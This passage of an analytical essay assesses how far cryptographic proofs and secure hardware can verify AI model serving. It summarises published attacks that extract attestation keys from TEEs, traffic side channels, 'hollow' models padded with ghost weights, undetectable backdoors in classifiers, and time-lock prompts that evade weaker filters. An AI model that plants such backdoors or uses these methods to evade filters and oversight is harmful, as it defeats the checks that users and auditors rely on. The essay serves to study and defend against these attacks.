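Longer contexts take disproportionately more time because attention compares every token with all earlier ones. One sequence of 16,384 tokens took Sable 397.5 seconds, while four sequences of 4,096, with the same total number of tokens, took 253. A rough calculation from these two times shows how this continues. The long sequence involves 16 times as much attention as one short sequence, and the four short ones together involve four times as much. The difference of 144 seconds therefore corresponds to 12 units of attention, or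 12 seconds per unit. Of the 397.5 seconds, about 193 go to attention and 205 to everything else. With eight times as many tokens, attention takes 64 times as long and the rest eight times as long:

64 × 193 + 8 × 205 ≈ 14,000 seconds, or almost four hours.

That figure is for 131,072 tokens and assumes a GPU with enough memory. A million tokens would take more than nine days. Models that look only at nearby tokens in most of their layers would take much less time, and Solberg mentions them as a way to reduce the cost. Splitting the work among many GPUs would shorten the wait but not lower the price.

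The gap between the provers and frontier models is harder to estimate because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their best models. For a mixture-of-experts model, the number of parameters used per token matters more than the total. If a frontier model used ten times as many per token as Llama 4 Maverick, and proving time grew in proportion, FlashProve would prove about 11 tokens per second on one H100, which is slow but not unreasonable. A similar argument can't be made for encrypted inference, because the largest model in the table has only 13 billion parameters and already generates just a hundred or so tokens per hour.

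Neither kind of cryptography is close to practical for a full training run. VeriLoRA reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues measured a similar proving time, 253 seconds for a seven-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, but give a slowdown of 11,100 times. That slowdown implies that the step itself takes 0.023 seconds, which is less than an A100 needs for the forward pass alone, so VeriLoRA's ratio is more believable. At that ratio, proving every step of a three-month training run would take the same machines about 250 years.

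Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose proving only the steps that an auditor picks. Xia and colleagues cite one system that already commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning, though it checks the selected parts by rerunning them in secure hardware instead of proving them. Making these commitments made training 11–36% slower, and for a 14-billion-parameter model the developer had to store 179–304 GB per 2,048 training examples.

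## Whether secure hardware holds against the people who operate it

Because encrypted computation is still slow, hardware advocates see TEEs as currently the only practical way to keep a prompt secret from the company that runs the server. Cryptographers object that this company owns the chip, so its staff can open the server, swap parts and take as long as they like. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers showed that some such attacks cost very little.

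### Memory encryption that repeats itself

A confidential VM's data is readable only inside the processor. Most of it sits in separate memory modules on the motherboard, so the processor encrypts whatever it sends there. Server processors from Intel and AMD do this deterministically. The ciphertext c depends only on the key, the address and the data:

c = E(key, address, data).

Writing the same value to the same address twice therefore produces the same ciphertext twice. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for defending TEEs against physical attacks, calls this a major root cause of two of the attacks described below, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

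Suppose a program stores a patient's test result, "positive" or "negative", at a fixed address. An observer watching the memory sees one of two ciphertexts, say 7F or 2C, and can decrypt neither. But once they learn that 2C appeared for a patient with a negative result, they can read every later result at that address. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the researchers' method as a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plaintext when the data has few possible values. The 2025 attack CipherSteal used repeated ciphertexts to steal the input data of neural networks running inside TEEs.

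Deterministic encryption also lets an attacker restore old data. If an account changes from "active" to "blocked", an attacker who kept the earlier ciphertext can put it back. The processor then reads "active", because nothing in the ciphertext shows when it was written.

Intel had already solved the first problem on PCs, where SGX, its TEE for individual programs, mixed a value that changed with every write into the encryption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that the server version dropped this so that it could encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. The server version also lost the protection against restoring old data.

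### Four attacks on memory modules

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Design property at fault | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | The memory modules, or in some cases only software | under $10 | The processor trusts the module's stated size | Fake attestation reports and backdoors into AMD's confidential VMs |
| Battering RAM (2025) | The motherboard, briefly | under €50 | Deterministic encryption | Secrets from protected memory of the older DDR4 type |
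| WireTap (2025) | The motherboard | up to $1,000 | Deterministic encryption | An Intel SGX attestation key, also with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The motherboard and the operating system's kernel | under $1,000 | Deterministic encryption | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential VM, with the newer DDR5 |

ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the BadRAM team's website on its equipment and results. In BadRAM, a memory module reports more capacity than it has, so two addresses lead to the same memory cell. The processor's access rules protect the cell under one address but not the other. Intel and AMD released fixes, but according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, the same team's Battering RAM bypasses those fixes. It creates the duplicate addresses only after the server has started,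 when the processor no longer checks for them.

The other attacks in the table also use an interposer, a small circuit between a memory module and its slot. The interposers for Battering RAM and WireTap cost $50 to $1,000, according to *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) by Keysight, a company that sells test equipment. Briefly's *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX ECDSA Key via DDR4 Memory-Bus Interposer* reports that WireTap's developers say they took their key from a machine "in fully trusted status", so the machine had no missing updates that would have warned a client.

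TEE.fail extended WireTap to current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their set-up from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000, which suggested that only well-funded laboratories posed a threat. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. This is a real obstacle for an intruder, but not for the operator, who installed the operating system.

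### Why a leaked attestation key is so damaging

An attacker who steals the key for the hospital's connection to one confidential VM can read what the hospital sends to that VM until the provider replaces the key. If he steals an attestation key, he can make a fake machine pass as genuine.

In the earlier toy example of attestation, approved software had the measurement 92. A forger writes 92 into his own report, adds the client's fresh random number and his public key, and signs the report with the stolen key. All the hospital's checks succeed, although the report comes from an ordinary computer whose memory he can read. A key server that relied on the same checks would send him the model's weights.

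The stolen key also works on other machines. Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for both SGX and TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines, because both depend on the same key. They tested this on software for running applications in TDX, including a language model's front end, which passed the checks for both Intel and NVIDIA hardware while running without any protection.

The researchers presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as if it were their own, so the attack did not require NVIDIA's signing key. Such a report shows that a real confidential GPU exists, but the client relies on the confidential VM to ensure that this GPU does the work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's system by IBM and Ohio State University, likewise concludes that anyone who compromises the VM also undermines the GPU's protection.

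A secret is especially exposed when many machines share it. Secret Network, a blockchain system, gives all its validating servers the same master key and keeps it inside SGX. Chuang and colleagues attacked one server and obtained this key, which decrypts the whole network's confidential data. Model weights are similarly exposed because a provider copies them to every server that runs the model. An attacker who compromises one server can get all the weights, but only the prompts sent to that server.

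### Attacks that need no physical access

AMD and Intel promise protection against a malicious hypervisor, so software attacks test that promise more directly. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reviews a long series of these attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP. CacheWarp returned parts of a virtual machine's (VM's) state to an earlier version. EntrySign let attackers load their own microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor. StackWarp corrupted a VM's data or redirected its program. AMD fixed all three with updates.

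Newer processors have had flaws too. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how a malicious hypervisor can cause a VM's latest changes to be lost on fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC servers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw in some Zen 5 products that lets an administrator interfere with a VM's integrity. AMD rates the severity of this second flaw at 5.9 out of 10 and has released or scheduled fixes.

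Updates help only if clients can tell which servers have them. AMD therefore derives a different signing key for each firmware version. The chip contains a secret seed, s₂₅₅, and calculates the others from it by

s_(v−1) = hash(s_v).

Firmware version 4 receives s₄. It can hash s₄ to get s₃, but it cannot invert the hash to get s₅. An attacker who breaks version 4 can therefore forge reports for version 4 and earlier, but a client who insists on version 5 is safe from these forgeries.

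Shen and Qin obtained s₂₅₅ itself on EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP, without touching the hardware. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which the usual threat model for confidential computing allows. He runs an old, vulnerable version of the firmware and exploits a missing write protection on the seed. From the seed he can derive the keys for every version, including versions in which AMD has fixed the old firmware's vulnerability.

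AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware released since 2021. AMD told Shen and Qin that the second step required no action because it depends on the first. This is a poor answer because an operator can reinstall the old firmware, and the version keys are meant to prevent a break of old firmware from affecting trust in new firmware. The code that accepts the old firmware is fixed in the chip, so AMD cannot change it with an update. However, Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan, and a cautious client could refuse reports from those processors.

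Other software attacks measure side effects of running a program. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) examines one on Intel TDX that can recover data from code whose running time depends on that data. Flashbots, which builds blockchain software, considered its products safe because it trusts its cloud providers not to tamper with the hypervisor. That may be sensible for its business, but it gives up the protection that TDX is supposed to provide.

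### What the chipmakers exclude

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. It gave the team behind Battering RAM the same reply in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel also considers the interposer attacks out of scope, and says that TEE.fail extends the earlier work to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6.

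Even if Intel changed its mind, it could not repair the machines already in use. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that microcode updates cannot change the memory encryption engine. The researchers expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. Fixing the problem requires a new processor design that varies the ciphertext while still supporting large memories.

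AMD sometimes fixes problems that it excludes from its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers one such attack, which requires physical access, and AMD released firmware updates for it starting in November 2025. AMD also excludes some attacks that are not physical. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, it excludes leaks that a malicious hypervisor can exploit through features for sharing cache and memory bandwidth, and advises programmers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secrets. Cryptographic libraries such as HACL\* already do this, but most of the software that handles a prompt does not.

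Designers have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. Large cloud providers guard their buildings, and most intruders get in through software. A chip that withstood a skilled attacker with unlimited time might be too expensive or too slow for ordinary servers. But buyers may not know about the exclusion. NVIDIA counts the cloud provider among the parties that its architecture treats as untrusted, yet it doesn't mention physical attacks in its lists of what the design does and does not protect. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, says explicitly that users have to trust whoever physically hosts the hardware not to attack it. The host is usually the cloud provider, whose software users have been told not to trust.

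The GPU itself is harder to judge. NVIDIA's H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its direct links to other GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), while the Blackwell generation encrypts both. Gu and colleagues consider the H100's memory difficult to probe because it shares a dense package with the processor, and an attacker would probably destroy the chip. They had to work out much of the design from patents and intercepted messages because most of NVIDIA's implementation is secret. A lack of published attacks on the H100 is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

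### Guarded sites and lists of approved machines

An attestation report does not show where the machine is. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to join any service that accepts valid reports from strangers, as some blockchain networks do. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes matching the usual report with a second statement, signed by the cloud provider, from a separate security chip in the server. The client could then confirm that the VM runs in the provider's data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsement by an organisation for the same purpose.

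A stricter method accepts only specific processors known to be in guarded buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting one or both methods. Apple's ledger of the Google machines in its Private Cloud Compute fleet offers a similar safeguard. A key from a server outside the fleet would be useless, because the ledger would not list that server.

These measures work against outsiders but do little against the cloud provider, which guards the building and decides which machines to endorse. A public list of endorsed machines would at least make a false entry easier to discover.

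Providers can also make it hard to target a person by hiding which machine handles that person's requests. If 10 of a service's 10,000 machines are compromised and each request goes to a random machine, a single request has a 0.1% chance of reaching a compromised one. If a hospital sends 1,000 letters in separate requests, there is a 63% chance that at least one leaks, and the average number of leaks is one. Random routing therefore protects occasional users well, but it does not protect the model's weights, which are on all the machines.

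Public logs of approved software, such as the one Cloudflare keeps for WhatsApp, are only as reliable as the attestation keys. A provider with a stolen key can name an approved program in the attestation report while running a different one.

### What the size and timing of an answer reveal

Some leaks do not require access to the server. Chatbots usually stream an answer a few tokens at a time, and encryption hides the text of each packet but not its size or when it was sent. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot that sends one word per packet, with 40 bytes of overhead. "Benign" then takes 46 bytes and "malignant" takes 49, so anyone who can watch the hospital's internet connection learns something about the diagnosis.

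In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested how much such patterns reveal. Using traffic from 28 popular language models, they trained classifiers to recognise conversations about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. For many of the models, they estimate that an observer could identify 5–20% of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. An internet provider or a government could do this without breaking the encryption.

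McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences: random padding, sending several tokens together, and adding extra packets. Each made the classifiers less accurate, but none stopped them completely. A provider could go further and send packets of equal size at equal intervals. The number of packets would still show roughly how long the answer was, unless the provider also padded every answer to the same length. Sending the whole answer at once hides the timing of the tokens, but users can't start reading until the answer is complete.

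### Which adversaries TEEs stop

TEEs protect best against people who can reach a server only through its software, such as a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor or an administrator who works remotely. Researchers have repeatedly found ways for such people to get in, but AMD could fix most of the flaws, and clients can insist on updated machines. AMD's Milan processors are the clearest exception. Side channels that the makers exclude from their threat models remain a risk even on updated processors.

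The evidence that secure hardware protects secrets is much weaker when the attacker can open the server. Current Intel and AMD processors do not reliably protect secrets from a person who has an interposer and controls the host's software. A technician acting alone would have to get past the guards and other staff, and might wait a long time for a particular patient's letter. The operator as an organization does not face these obstacles, nor does a government that can compel it to cooperate.

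A TEE gives real protection to a hospital that trusts a large cloud company but worries about hackers and rogue employees, but not to a developer that wants to run its most valuable model in a data centre controlled by a hostile state. The state can spend as long as it needs taking a server apart, and a single success gives it the weights.

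## What a valid proof leaves unproven

If proofs required no extra computation and every answer came with one, the hospital would know that each answer came from the committed weights. Some critics accept this but object that it may be the wrong thing to know. The provider may normally serve a slightly different function. The weights may be less valuable than they seem or contain behaviour that no test reveals, and a correctly computed answer can still do harm.

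### The integer version and the served version

The fastest provers for large models prove the computation of an integer version of the model, while most providers serve the floating-point original. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on a standard set of Wikipedia text and found that they agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Two common 8-bit versions of the same model agreed with the original at 95.5% and 93.9% of positions.

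Small disagreements matter because each token influences all later ones. If the two versions agreed on each token independently, they would write the same first 20 tokens only

0.863²⁰ ≈ 5%

of the time. Models are usually more certain about their own text than about Wikipedia's, so the true figure is probably higher. Even so, a provider that serves the original will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer, because the surrogate would have written something else.

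Models with similar average scores can still behave differently. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 92.2% and the original 93.9%. But the integer version began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original and 324 for one of the ordinary 8-bit versions. An auditor who has tested the original for safety therefore cannot assume that the results hold for the integer version.

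One solution is to serve the surrogate itself, so that customers get exactly the model the proof covers. Solberg's integer function fixes every rounding step and sampling decision, so each prompt and random seed has exactly one correct answer. He also wrote serving software that computes this function bit for bit. For a single user, this software generated 27.5 tokens per second, while standard software running the 16-bit original generated 21.0. With 32 users, it generated tokens at 79% of the speed of an 8-bit floating-point version and took 38.8 seconds instead of 14.6 to process the prompts. Customers also lose some accuracy, but they can measure the loss.

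The proven statement also has to include details that are easy to forget, such as when the answer ends. Without a stopping rule, a valid answer that has been cut short still counts as valid. A provider could cut "5 mg daily, but never with warfarin" after the word "daily" and still have a proof. Solberg's statement includes a stopping rule. He says that Anthropic's FlashProve, a competing system, accepts a cut-off answer as if it were complete.

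Song also objects that surrogates can leak information about the model's hidden intermediate values. If rounding sometimes prevents an honest provider from producing a proof, each failure depends on those values. If one answer in 2²⁰ (about a million) fails, someone who sends that many requests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. The provider cannot hide the failure by announcing an outage, because the outage would reveal the same information.

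Song's alternative, a rounding tolerance for each floating-point operation, avoids such failures as long as the chip's software stays within the stated bounds. If the software exceeds them, honest providers' proofs fail, but no additional cheats pass. The tolerance still leaves a provider some room for shortcuts, which bit-exact proofs eliminate for providers willing to change what they serve.

### Weights that do no work

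A commitment fixes a model's weights but does not show what properties they have. Anyone can recompute an open model's commitment from the published weights, but outsiders have nothing to compare a closed model's commitment with.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider could exploit this. The provider announces a large model made up of a small model and "ghost weights" that don't affect the output. It runs only the small model to answer customers. When an auditor asks for a proof of some answer, the provider correctly proves that the large model gives the same answer.

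A provider can easily add layers that don't change a model's output. Each part of a transformer layer adds its result to its input, so it turns x into x + F(x). If all the weights in F are zero, the output is x + 0 = x, so the provider can append as many of these layers as it likes.

Widening the vectors takes more care, because normalization subtracts the mean of all the numbers in a vector and divides by their standard deviation. The provider therefore copies the whole vector. For example, (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (−1, 1). The doubled vector (1, 3, 1, 3) has the same mean and standard deviation, so it becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1). The provider sets the weights so that the copies never mix, and the output step reads only the first copy. Some models reuse their input table to calculate the final scores, which would double every score, so in those models the provider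 halves the vector just before that step.

Gong and colleagues tested this on a desktop processor, using zkGPT's proof procedure and 64-token prompts. The small model had six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. The table gives times as multiples of the small model's times.

| Model that runs | Declared model | Reading the prompt | Generating a token | Proving | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
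| 6 layers, width 512 | the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45.6 KB |
| 6 layers, width 512 | 12 layers, width 512 | 1 | 1 | 1.69 | 83.5 KB |
| 6 layers, width 512 | 6 layers, width 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1.87 | 48.2 KB |
| 6 layers, width 512 | 12 layers, width 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 4.81 | 88.3 KB |
| 12 layers, width 1,024 | the same | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.74 | 88.3 KB |

The last two rows compare a hollow model with a genuine one of the same declared size. Their proofs are the same size and take almost the same time to produce, but the hollow model takes less than a third as long as the genuine one to generate tokens.

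The proof system works as intended here. It correctly shows that the committed weights give this answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the provider needed much computation to produce it.

The attack also saves money only if the provider rarely has to prove its answers. A proof for the hollow model takes as long as one for a real model of the declared size, and proving an answer usually takes far more computation than generating it, even with the newest provers. Gong and colleagues therefore assume that auditors check only occasional answers.

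The committee that accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy called the motive for such an attack weak. Users often judge a model by the quality of its answers, so they may notice if the provider greatly exaggerates its size, and a small exaggeration may gain the provider little. Gong and colleagues point out that companies advertise parameter counts and that many pricing schemes depend on them. They also found that the cryptocurrency firms Ledger and CoinGecko state in their glossaries that such proofs include the model's size.

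The committee's objection is convincing for most customers. The commitment still prevents the provider from changing the weights later, so a hospital that tested the committed model, or saw a proven benchmark score for it, gets the quality it expected. The attack matters more to people who pay for or regulate model size itself. But it only makes a model look larger than it is, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to stay below a regulatory threshold.

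Defences exist, but none is complete. The provider could also prove that its weight matrices are not all zero, but this would take more computation and still not be enough. Two neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights cancel each other exactly, even if none of those weights is zero. Auditors could instead send difficult prompts during checks, or switch off parts of the model to see whether its answers change. Gong and colleagues say that such tests make cheating riskier without ruling it out. They also suggest secure hardware, which could force the provider to carry out the useless multiplications, but the customer would still get the small model's answers.

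### Backdoors that nobody can find

Even if a hospital has a model's weights and knows that the model uses all of them, the model could still contain a backdoor, a secret way to alter an input so that the model gives the answer an attacker wants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can sometimes hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

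Their first construction works for any classifier. The trainer adds a component that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature on it. If the signature is valid, the component changes the model's decision. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures. As long as the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only query the model will therefore never find an input on which it differs from an honest model. But a person who reads the weights might notice the extra component.

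The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data. For every efficient test D that receives both, the difference

|Pr[D(honest model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1]|

is negligible. The theorem covers a simple kind of network with one hidden layer. The weights of that layer are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. Hidden neuron i calculates

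cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)),

where g_i is a random vector and b_i a random number. A malicious trainer picks a secret vector s and draws every g_i so that g_i·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. A neuron that gave 0.81 now gives about −0.81. Since the decision depends on the sign of a weighted sum of these values, it flips.

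To recognise the doctored vectors, an auditor would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe the problem is infeasible to solve because it is at least as hard as some well-studied lattice problems.

This backdoor would also survive a proof of training, because the trainer follows the declared procedure on the declared data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers. Committing to the starting weights doesn't help either, since the trainer can commit to doctored ones. An auditor could stop this backdoor by supplying the random seed after the developer has committed to the data and the procedure, but that would not stop a backdoor that the developer planted through the training data.

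The theorem also limits robustness certificates. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a classifier can look exactly like a robust one even though a small change to any input would flip its decision. A sound certifier must reject this classifier. A certifier that is also efficient must nearly always reject the robust classifiers too, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to tell the two apart. Efficient certifiers can therefore be sound, but they will fail to certify some robust networks.

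Given its assumptions, the theorem rules out an efficient inspection method that finds every backdoor in every kind of network. It does not show that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors, because the second construction applies to small networks with random hidden layers, not to trained transformers. Attackers may also leave clumsier backdoors that researchers can find.

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, use the fact that for some problems, you can work out one answer from the answers to random questions. Suppose the correct rule is to multiply by 3 modulo 101, and a model follows it everywhere except at 20, where an attacker has planted a wrong answer. To get the answer for 20 without asking about it directly, the user picks a random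 number, say 50, and asks about 70 (20 + 50) and 50. The model gives 8 and 49. The difference is −41, which is 60 modulo 101, the correct answer for 20.

If a model is wrong on 1% of inputs, this method fails at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over several random numbers makes failure much rarer. The attacker cannot target the user's question because the model never sees it. But the method works only because the correct rule is linear, though the 2024 paper extends it to polynomials and some other functions with known structure. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in summarising a patient's letter.

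### Filters with less computing power than the model

Developers who cannot be sure what is inside a model could filter its inputs and outputs. In 2025, Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues argued in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that these filters also have limits.

Ball and colleagues prove that for some language models, an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has carried out a certain number of steps in sequence. For example, if an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes a million steps to solve, a model that can run a million steps can recover the request, but a filter limited to 100,000 cannot. They also show that filtering outputs can be infeasible. Both results rely on cryptographic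 assumptions.

Their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe is too strong as practical advice. The theorem about prompts shows only that some models have this weakness, and it depends on the filter having less computing power than the model. A provider could run a filter as powerful as the model, although this might double its costs.

The result also concerns filters that judge what a text means, and does not affect rules about actions. A fixed list of permitted payees blocks payments to anyone else, even if no filter can read the instruction or the model has a backdoor.

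### Writing down the right property

Rules about actions help only if somebody chooses the right ones. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, first released in 2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry explain why choosing them is harder for AI than for other software. For a car in rush-hour traffic, engineers may not be able to list everything in the environment that matters. If they model the other drivers as able to do anything, the verifier will report many accidents that could never happen.

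Choosing the property to prove is difficult too. It is unclear how to specify the part of the car that distinguishes people from other objects. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it must always keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This specification is precise and does not mention machine learning.

This is a good answer, but it moves some of the difficulty to the sensors. The car can check its distance only from objects it detects. If its sensors miss a pedestrian, every distance it measures may be large enough when it hits her.

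Seshia and colleagues propose finding assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for safety and that the system can check while it runs. In the water tank example, a monitor could raise an alarm when the level falls faster than the world model allows. If a pipe bursts when the level is 50, there is time to react, but if the level is 14, the backup adds 3 and the tank loses 8, so within the same minute the level drops to 9, which is below the permitted minimum. Monitoring therefore works best when the system stays well away from its limits.

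In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson applied a broader version of this criticism to the provable-safety programme. He argues that for the dangers people fear most, such as an engineered pandemic, nobody has an accurate enough world model or could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use one. He doubts that AI will solve this soon. He also points out that users of a physical machine still have to inspect it, even when they have a proof about it.

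The attacks on servers' memory modules support Dickson's last point. His argument is strong against any promise that an AI system will never contribute to a pandemic, but much weaker against proofs about software, where the specification describes what a program does and the main physical assumption is that the processor works.

### The incompleteness argument

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a list of a million coin toss results almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

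Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string x. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that for any sound formal system there is a limit beyond which it cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and print the x in that statement. The program has to contain the rules of the formal system, which might take 10,000 bits, and the number n, which takes about 20. So a program of roughly 10,000 bits prints x, although the system has proved that no program of up to a million bits can.

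The theorem is correct, and it closely follows a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It shows that a fixed verifier cannot prove that a case is both compliant and complex. The obstacle is proving complexity, which certification does not require. The theorem therefore does not support Hasan's inference that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity.

The mistake is clear from a simple policy under which an output complies if its first binary digit is 0. About half of all cases comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. A checker that reads one digit can certify every compliant case, however complex. The same is true of any policy that a program can check for each case in finite time.

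Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each case instead. But the paper already defines certification as a fixed verifier accepting a proof for the given case, so if the inference were right, it would rule out this remedy too.

No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever break a given rule. Proof-carrying code can work despite this limit because the checker can reject any program that arrives without a valid proof. It will also reject some safe programs, which their developers will have to rewrite in a form they can prove safe.

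### Narrow properties

Supporters of provable safety, such as Tegmark and Omohundro, answer most of these objections by proposing to start with modest properties. For example, engineers could try to prove that a DNA synthesis machine never runs an order without a valid signature from an approved reviewer. They would not need a model of viruses or the human body. The property would hold even if the AI that placed the order had a backdoor, because the proof would be about the machine's control software.

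This reply rebuts the claim that formal verification is useless for AI safety, but it is less convincing as a defence of the larger goal of guaranteeing that a powerful AI system does no serious harm. Someone still has to decide which DNA orders to sign, and that decision requires the biological knowledge that Dickson says nobody can formalise. A long list of narrow properties also protects only against the harms its writers thought of.

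The hospital could use a narrow property too. An ordinary program could check that each drug in the summary appears with the same dose in the patient's letter. This would catch a model that changed 5 mg to 50 mg, whether through an error, a backdoor or a planted instruction. It would miss a summary that left out the patient's allergy to the drug, unless someone had thought to require that allergies be included.
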